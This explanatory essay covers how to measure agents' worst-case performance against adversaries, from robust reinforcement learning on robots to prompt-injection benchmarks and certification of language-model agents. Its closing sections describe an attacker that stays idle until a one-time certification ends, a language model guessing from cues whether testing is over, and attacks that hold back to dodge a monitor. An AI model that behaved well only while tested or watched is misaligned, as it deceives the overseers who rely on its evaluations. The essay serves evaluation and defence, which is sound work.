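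The next experiment used a coupled set, an ellipsoid in which the adversary chooses 2,400 numbers subject to one overall limit. For small ellipsoids, the noisy search found higher costs than the deterministic one, up to 80% higher on 2 × 2 grids. The deterministic search had apparently got stuck. For large ellipsoids, the two methods agreed again. These ellipsoids contained almost every possible model, and the set of all models is rectangular.

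This pattern could mislead an evaluator who wants to know how much worse an agent does against a rectangular adversary than against a coupled one. The deterministic search would find the correct figure for the rectangular set, but it might stop at too mild a figure for the coupled one. The evaluator would then overestimate the gap, because part of it would come from the incomplete search on the coupled set rather than from the rectangular adversary's extra power. The noisy search reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. Li and colleagues ran it for only 100 steps, far fewer than their theorem requires, so the true worst case may be worse than either method reported.

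Both methods also need a rule for when to stop. On randomly generated rectangular problems, Li and colleagues compared their deterministic search with an earlier gradient method. With 100 states, the earlier method would have needed more than 10¹⁸ steps to meet its guarantee, so they stopped it once a step changed the value by no more than 0.00002. Its results still came within 2.5% of the deterministic search's. In a rectangular set, a search that has stopped improving is usually close to the answer because there are no false minima, but in a coupled set it may have stopped at a false minimum.

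### Fixed and rate-limited adversaries for simulated robots

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 compared adversaries on simulated walking robots. The agents were small neural networks that learned each task from scratch, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The studies' methods still matter because the researchers were in much the same position as someone evaluating a large agent today. They could not list every state of a simulated robot, and they had to train a second network to play the adversary.

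Zouitine and colleagues, who proposed the limit on how fast parameters can change, used five tasks with three uncertain parameters each, such as friction and the masses of body parts. The ranges were so wide that in the Ant task, one leg could weigh up to 75 times its default. The researchers trained an adversary against each finished agent for five million steps. With every range scaled to run from 0 to 1, the adversary could move the parameters by 0.001 per step. A run lasted 1,000 steps, just long enough for it to take one parameter across its whole range.

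Each agent was also run five times in each of 1,000 fixed models, which were built using ten values of each parameter. The table gives the results for agents trained with M2TD3, which puts no rate limit on the adversary during training. Each figure is an average over ten independently trained agents.

| Task | Trained rate-limited adversary | Average of 1,000 fixed models | Worst of 1,000 fixed models |
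|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,622 | 5,577 | 2,323 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,671 | 4,001 | 2,032 |
| Hopper | 1,120 | 1,193 | 274 |
| HumanoidStandup | 102,839 | 109,598 | 71,901 |
| Walker | 4,078 | 4,311 | 2,214 |

If a rate-limited adversary can choose where the parameters start, it can pick the worst fixed model and stay there, so the figures in its column should never exceed those in the last column. But they are 1.4 to 4.1 times as high, and all are within 9% of the average over the fixed models.

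Much of this probably comes from the starting point. Zouitine and colleagues started their scripted adversaries, which follow a preset rule, from random parameters. If the trained adversary started the same way, it would often have been far from a corner of the parameter range. A corner is 500 to 870 steps from the middle, depending on how one measures distance, so the robot would spend most of the run in fairly harmless conditions. The result would then be correct for a narrower question, but an evaluator who has no idea where the parameters start couldn't rely on it.

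The fixed-model column has its own bias, because the lowest of 1,000 noisy averages is low partly by chance. If all the models were equally good and each five-run average had a standard error of 10, the lowest average would fall about 32 below the true value. An evaluator can remove this bias by rerunning the apparently worst model with fresh randomness.

The adversary's training may also have fallen short. Zouitine and colleagues found that the agents' returns dropped quickly and then levelled off, which they took as evidence that the adversary had converged. As with the grid problem, a level curve shows only that the search had stopped improving. On Hopper, one of their scripted adversaries reduced the return of agents trained against a rate-limited adversary to 2,228, while the trained adversary reduced it only to 2,511. The script moved each parameter in a straight line towards a corner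 of the range, by at most 0.001 per step, which could slightly exceed the rate limit if that limit applies to the straight-line distance across all three parameters.

The choice of test also changes which agent looks better. On Ant, agents trained on randomly varied models scored 7,247 against the rate-limited adversary, while M2TD3 agents scored 5,622. But with the masses fixed at their worst values, the agents trained on randomly varied models had an average return of 20, compared with 2,323 for the M2TD3 agents. An evaluator who used only the rate-limited test would have missed this weakness and chosen the agents trained on randomly varied models.

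### What training against an unrestricted adversary cost

Zouitine and colleagues used unrestricted adversaries only in training. Their results therefore don't show how far a finished agent's worst case falls when the rate limit goes. They do show what happened to agents that trained without the limit:

| Task | Average return, trained without limit | Average return, trained with limit | Worst fixed model, trained without limit | Worst fixed model, trained with limit |
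|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,577 | 7,367 | 2,323 | −271 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,001 | 8,468 | 2,032 | 3,287 |
| Hopper | 1,193 | 2,757 | 274 | 333 |
| HumanoidStandup | 109,598 | 130,305 | 71,901 | 73,428 |
| Walker | 4,311 | 5,071 | 2,214 | 2,604 |

The rate limit raised the average return over the fixed models by 18% to 131%. Its effect on the return under the worst fixed model was less consistent. That return rose clearly in HalfCheetah and fell sharply in Ant, while the differences in the other three environments were smaller than the variation between training runs.

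Besides adding the limit, the rate-limited version of M2TD3 used a single trained adversary, whereas M2TD3 normally keeps several candidate worst cases during training and resets them from time to time. RARL, an older method of adversarial training, showed an even larger effect. On HalfCheetah, its agents averaged 207 without the limit and 6,092 with it, while agents trained with no adversary averaged 2,351. Training against an adversary that is too strong can evidently prevent an agent from learning the task.

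The headline improvement of up to 2.9 times is easy to misread because it is measured on a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. It means the gain over ordinary training, averaged over the tasks, was 2.9 times M2TD3's gain. In raw scores against the rate-limited adversary, the advantage over M2TD3 on Ant was 28%. The raw scores are also safer to rely on because M2TD3's raw score on HumanoidStandup was slightly below that of ordinary training, while its scaled score was above. Agents that could see the current parameters had a scaled score of 3.07, only slightly above the 2.9 of agents that couldn't.

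### When a more restricted attacker finds lower scores

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared two attackers on a similar set of robot tasks. Both could disturb the robot's observations, its actions, or both, by at most ε at each step. One of them, the coupled attacker, was also limited in how much it could change the disturbance from one step to the next, usually to ε/5. The paper gives wind as an example of a disturbance that changes gradually. Disturbing an action changes where the robot goes next, so it effectively changes the transition probabilities. Disturbing an observation misleads the agent about its state without changing those probabilities, but the freer and more restricted attackers can still be compared in the same way.

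Ten agents were trained with each method. Each finished agent then faced a new attacker trained against it, and its return was averaged over 100 runs. The result reported for each method is that of the median agent. The uncoupled attacker can use any sequence of disturbances available to the coupled one, and many others, so an agent's true worst-case return against the uncoupled attacker can't be higher than against the coupled one.

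The measured scores didn't follow this order. For agents trained with WocaR-PPO, a leading defence at the time, the attack did the most damage when the coupling limit was about 0.02. As Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit further, the agent's score went up. Above 2ε the limit has no effect, since two disturbances of size ε can't differ by more than that. A limit close to zero also weakened the attack, but theory predicts that.

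Liang and colleagues give two explanations. The one that accounts for the anomaly is that the limit leaves fewer attacks to search through, which makes a good one easier to find. The other is that a steady push unbalances a robot more easily than pushes that alternate between left and right. That may well be why the most damaging attacks are smooth, but it can't explain the anomaly, because the uncoupled attacker can push steadily too.

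For example, suppose an attacker pushes a robot ten times, each time to the left or to the right, and the robot falls only if all ten pushes go the same way. An unrestricted attacker can choose from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, while an attacker that may change direction at most once can choose from only 20. Both sets contain the two sequences that topple the robot, so the true worst case is a fall for both attackers.

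If each attacker tries 50 sequences at random, the restricted attacker finds a fall with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and the free attacker with probability 1 − (1022/1024)⁵⁰, or 9%. Most evaluators would conclude that the robot withstands the free attacker and falls to the restricted one. The free attacker would need about 2,700 tries to be as reliable, so giving both attackers the same number of tries doesn't make the test fair. Each additional push doubles the number of sequences available to the free attacker but adds only two for the restricted attacker.

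Liang and colleagues chose the coupling limit partly by how well the attack worked in training, and the resulting number has no connection with how fast the wind changes. An evaluator who wants to claim that an agent withstands realistic disturbances has to take the limit from measurements of the environment. A limit chosen to help the search is still useful for finding strong attacks, because any attack found under it also counts against the agent under a looser limit.

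They also proposed a training method, GRAD, in which the agent trains against a growing collection of attackers. On the humanoid task, GRAD agents outscored rival methods by 17% under uncoupled attacks on their actions and by 40% under coupled ones, the kind they had trained against. Without an attack, their returns were similar to those of the rivals, so here robustness seems to have reduced ordinary performance only a little. But on the three simpler tasks, GRAD agents trained for 10 million steps and some of their rivals for only 2 million.

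A single fixed change could do as much harm as any of these attacks. When Liang and colleagues changed the range of one HalfCheetah motor, the GRAD agent's return fell from 6,047 to 1,369. On Walker, a stiffer foot joint reduced the return only from 4,359 to 4,204. The choice of parameters in the uncertainty set can therefore matter more than whether the adversary may change them during the run.

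### Using a searched worst case

Let W be the true worst case for some adversary, R the lowest return that a search finds, and e = R − W the search error, which is never negative apart from sampling noise. The gap that an experiment measures between a restricted and a free adversary is then

R_restricted − R_free = (W_restricted − W_free) + (e_restricted − e_free)

Only the first bracket is the real cost of the stronger adversary. In the grid problem, the coupled set was harder to search, which would make the cost look too large. In the robot experiments, the free attacker was harder to train, so the measured cost was negative.

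When the gap is negative, the error of the free search is at least R_free − R_restricted, because W_free ≤ W_restricted ≤ R_restricted. If the restricted attacker lowers an agent's score to 60 and the free attacker lowers it only to 75, the free search missed the true worst case by at least 15. The evaluator should then report at most 60 for both, because the free attacker could have copied the restricted one.

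The same reasoning suggests that the evaluator first search for attacks available to the most restricted adversary, then start each freer search from the best attack found so far. Scripted attacks are worth including too, since on Hopper a straight line did better than five million steps of training. For each adversary, the evaluator reports the lowest return from any attack within that adversary's limits, after repeating the run with fresh randomness. The reported returns then fall or stay the same as the adversary gains freedom, apart from sampling noise.

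Putting the figures in the right order doesn't guarantee that they are sound, because every search may have missed the same attack. An evaluator who can't also compute a lower bound should describe the result as the lowest return found and say how hard they searched.

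## Setting the adversary's power in tests of language-model agents

An evaluator can usually search for conditions that make a language-model agent fail, but can't compute a lower bound on its performance. The agent reads web pages, runs commands and calls other programs, and its state includes everything it has read and done so far. Nobody can list all the possible states or write down a transition table for them. The evaluator can still decide what the adversary may change and when, because the evaluator controls the agent's inputs during a test.

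### Fixed faults, altered pages and live opponents

A tool's reply determines what the agent sees next, so it takes the place of a transition. The uncertainty set then consists of ways the tools might behave.

The per-trajectory adversary gives a tool one unknown fault that lasts for the whole run. For example, a calendar tool might report every time in the wrong time zone. The agent may notice the fault when a meeting appears to start at 3 a.m. and allow for it from then on. The evaluator runs the task under each fault on a list and reports the lowest average score.

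The per-state adversary corrupts each page or tool separately before the run. It may choose any combination, including the same false price on two pages that the agent compares. Altering each page independently at random is a much weaker test. If each page has a 10% chance of being wrong, both are wrong in only 1% of runs, whereas two pages that copy their prices from the same database could both be wrong in 10% of runs.

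The per-step adversary is an opponent who reads the run and adapts, such as someone who operates a web server and sees each request. If the agent opens one of ten documentation pages at random and the opponent can alter one page, choosing that page beforehand affects 10% of runs, while waiting for the request affects all of them.

### Faults and attacks

Unlike a faulty tool, an attacker can choose when to interfere. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in a run, and the reply to one of them determines which folder it deletes. A fault that garbles one randomly chosen reply will garble that one in 1% of runs. An attacker who can alter one reply and is following the run can alter that one every time.

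The evaluator can simulate faults at random, using frequencies from logs, and report the average score, provided that the logs come from conditions like those in deployment. If a fault depends on what the agent does, as when a server slows down after many requests, the simulation has to reproduce that dependence, but it doesn't need to time the fault to do the most harm.

Logs are little help in setting limits for attackers, since someone who has never attacked may start tomorrow. Access is the main limit on attackers. A stranger who can post product reviews can change what the agent reads on a shop's website, but not the output of the agent's own commands. The evaluator should therefore base the limits for faults on measured frequencies and the limits for attackers on who can write to which inputs. An evaluator who treats randomly placed faults as evidence about attacks will probably report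 too high a score.

### What a test report has to state

A success rate for attacks is hard to interpret unless the report also states:

- which inputs the adversary can alter, such as web pages, tool replies, stored notes or messages from other agents
- how many of them it can alter in one run
- whether it prepares the alterations before the run or chooses them as the run unfolds
- what it knows about the agent, the task and any safeguards
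- how many attempts it gets, and whether the figure counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success.

The theory in the earlier sections assumes an adversary that knows the agent's policy completely. Human testers and attack programs have much less information about it, so they may miss attacks that such an adversary would find.

### How attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

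1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Two reports on the same agent and attacker could therefore give success rates of 1% and 63%, because one counts a single attempt and the other counts 100.

A record of no successful attacks is also limited evidence of safety. If 200 independent attacks have all failed, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that p, the success rate per attempt, is below 1.5%. At 1.5%, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

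Real attempts are rarely independent. Most of the published evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads during a task, such as an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that model by number of attempts, and VentureBeat gives them for its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety report released with a new model) covers Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from a single attempt.

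| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen-based tasks | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios, and the attacker made 200 attempts at each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. If every attempt had that same independent chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would break 66% of them. But all the successes were in one scenario, so the average overstated the success rate in the other 13. In that one scenario the rate was about 7.5%, far above the average, and ten attempts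 would give a 54% chance of success.

Repeating an attack also achieves nothing if the agent always responds to the same input in the same way. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

Detection makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and each failure gets the attacker blocked with probability 5%. The attacker then has a 17% chance of ever succeeding, compared with 63% for 100 undetected attempts. But an attacker can spread the attempts over many victims, for example by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. At 1% each, the expected number of successes is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent.

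### What developers' system cards report

Few developers publish results by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic did. OpenAI added prompt-injection results for the three GPT-5.6 models in August, but as average rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives them as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna look the hardest to attack. Anthropic's July card shows the opposite order, with success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of attempts may not explain the reversal, and readers can't tell from a single average whether it does.

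The 15-attempt figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which grew out of public competitions. Dziemian (2026) reports that in one competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded against every model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) uses a version of the benchmark with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. In the coding scenarios, it was 0.3% within 15.

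These attacks were all written before the test, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. The card therefore also gives results for Shade, a Gray Swan program that searches for attacks. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results for both versions against models using extended thinking but not the extra safeguard that checks tool replies for injected instructions.

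| Model | Earlier Shade, attempts | Earlier Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Both versions used the same scenarios and number of attempts, so the increase comes from a better search, not a more powerful adversary. Opus 5 was just as vulnerable when its measured rate was 2.68%. The better search also reversed the order of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

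The Fable 5.1 figures are for a system that includes a safety filter and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when the filter blocks a request. Every successful attack by either version of Shade went through the older model. With the extra safeguard switched on, the stronger version's success rate fell to 12.80%.

Anthropic calls this test "deliberately permissive", because real attackers can't usually practise on the exact scenarios or make hundreds of attempts unnoticed. That is a good reason not to read 56.87% as a forecast. But an adversary with this access can carry out these attacks, so the agent's worst case against one is at least that bad.

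A failed search for attacks doesn't show that an agent is secure. Willison (2026) says that a test in which 6,000 attempts failed offers "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that attacks of the same kind succeed less than 0.05% of the time. They wouldn't show how often other kinds of attack succeed, and a different attack can raise the measured success rate against the same model from 2.68% to 90.93%.

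### Two adversaries with different powers

Two research projects give their adversaries very different powers. In *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the adversary attacks one agent through a sequence of prompts in different environments. It can, for example, use a customer number found in one environment for an attack in another. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studies systems of several language-model agents and lets the adversary take over some of them.

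| | DREAM | MaMa |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary alters | The prompts the agent receives | The instructions of the agents it takes over |
| How much | A sequence of one to five steps | One agent in the main tests |
| When it chooses | After each reply | Before the run |
| What it knows | Everything it has learned in any environment | The system's design and the best earlier attacks |
| What counts | The share of steps that succeed | The average safety score for the worst five of 25 attacks |

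The adversary in DREAM chooses each step from a library of 1,986 prepared attacks, and after a failure it can go back to an earlier point and try something else. If going back also makes the agent forget the failed attempt, the adversary has a power that no opponent has in a single real run, and the result would describe the adversary's best of several runs.

The success rate across 12 models ranged from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B. These are rates per step, so they can't be compared directly with rates per run. Lu and colleagues also report that attacks with five steps in five environments were 4.8 times as severe as static tests suggested. That comparison may use their overall score, which sums the rewards for successful steps. If so, five successful steps would score almost five times as much as one even if adapting had no benefit.

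Their search finds a lower bound on the damage an adversary could do, because it considers only 20 to 30 candidate attacks at each step and ranks them by a rule of thumb. They describe it as approaching the "upper bound" of an agent's vulnerability, but the maximum may be higher.

In MaMa, the adversary can't change the tools or which agents communicate. Its choice of which agents to take over resembles the budget of wrong states described earlier, because it determines before the run which parts of the system will misbehave. However, each agent it takes over is still a language model that reads and responds to messages, so the agent can adapt its behaviour during the run even though the adversary fixed its instructions in advance.

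A judge model rated the safety of each run from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. In a travel-planning system with common defences, the adversary lowered the score from 4.89 to 1.66. Both scores are averages of the worst five of 25 runs, so the drop isn't just the result of picking bad runs. Nöther and colleagues then used the attacks to redesign the system automatically, which raised the score under attack to 3.81. Most redesigned systems stayed fairly safe with up to three hostile agents, although they had been optimised against only one.

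They expect a system that withstands hostile agents to withstand weaker adversaries too, and they tested this with instructions hidden in tool replies. In the travel planner, the attack success rate fell from 21% with the common defences to 0.7% after the redesign. In a personal assistant it fell only from 46% to 24%, and in a code-generation system it was about 10% both before and after. The mixed results are less surprising if neither adversary is strictly weaker. An adversary using a hostile agent controls that one agent completely, while an adversary who alters a tool reply can influence every agent that reads it.

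### What a finite test can certify

An attacker may also behave differently once the test is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm this can do. In the paper's setup, an evaluator watches a system one episode at a time and records whether each contains a violation. Once the evidence is good enough, the evaluator certifies the system, stops inspecting it and never withdraws the certificate. The attacker has access throughout and can see when certification happens.

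The attacker's strategy is to do nothing until then. The evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no test can tell the two apart, even if it adapts or uses secret random choices. After certification the attacker intervenes in every episode, and each intervention causes a violation with probability v. If S₀ is the episode after which an unattacked system passes and n is the total number of episodes, the expected number of violations after certification is

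v × E[max(n − S₀, 0)]

For v = 0.9 and a system that always passes after ten of 40 episodes, this is 27.

Delaying the decision doesn't help if a pass allows H further episodes without inspection. Let p be the violation rate without an attack, and suppose an unattacked system passes with probability at least 1 − γ. The attacker can then cause at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

additional violations on average. With H = 100, v = 0.9, p = 0.225 and a 95% chance of passing, that is 64. A stricter test reduces this number only if it also fails more unattacked systems.

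The test can still certify something about the period it covers. Singh's rule raises a running score after each good episode, lowers it after each violation, and certifies the system when the score reaches a threshold. With the settings in the experiments, a system that violates in at least 88% of episodes has at most a 0.625% chance of ever passing. This is a very weak claim, and Singh describes the 88% as a diagnostic setting, not a safety standard. On one of the robot tasks, three good episodes at the start are enough to pass. If testing continued indefinitely, even a system that violated in half of all episodes would eventually pass.

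Stronger claims take far more data. On another robot task, where the normal violation rate is 45%, ruling out a rate of 46% would take about 23,000 episodes on average, but the experiments allowed only 40. Even 23,000 episodes would provide no evidence about an attacker who waits until after certification to act. They would provide better evidence about natural faults, such as an unreliable network, because the timing of those faults doesn't depend on certification. The evaluator would still have to check that deployment resembles the test.

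Singh tried the waiting strategy on simulated robots controlled by language models. A violation meant the models had ordered two robots too close together, whether or not they touched. On the first task, the system passed after three episodes, and 34 of the 36 usable episodes after that contained violations. The normal rate of 22.5% would give about eight. Waiting can help an attacker only if the intervention itself works, and on the second task the strategy gave 14 violations in 31 episodes, the same 45% as without an attack.

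A more careful experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out banking tasks. Each of 48 certified runs was continued on the same four tasks twice, once with the attack and once without it. With the attack, there were 96 violations in 192 tasks. Without it, 191 tasks had no violations and one timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the attack added an average of 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

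The attacker may not need to see the certificate. In another experiment, a language model used noisy signals to decide when to attack. The signals read "review" 80% of the time during the test and 20% afterwards. The model's average estimate of the probability that the test was over rose from 0.07 during the test to 0.74 afterwards. With coin tosses in place of the signals, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.49. The informative signals increased violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per run of eight uninspected tasks. But some outcomes were missing, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the increase shrinks to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero.

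If inspection continues during deployment, the attacker no longer gains by waiting. Singh tested a monitor that keeps a running score during deployment and permanently stops the agent when violations become too frequent. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Over 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, the monitor reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81. It raised no alarm in 48 deployments without an attack.

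Part of the reduction came from the agent doing less work, since it completed an average of 12.21 tasks before the monitor stopped it or the deployment ended. At the original rate of one violation per two tasks, it would still have committed about six violations, so the attacker probably also held back to avoid an alarm. The monitor can't undo the violations that trigger it, so it is a poor safeguard for tasks where even one violation, such as an irreversible payment, is unacceptable.
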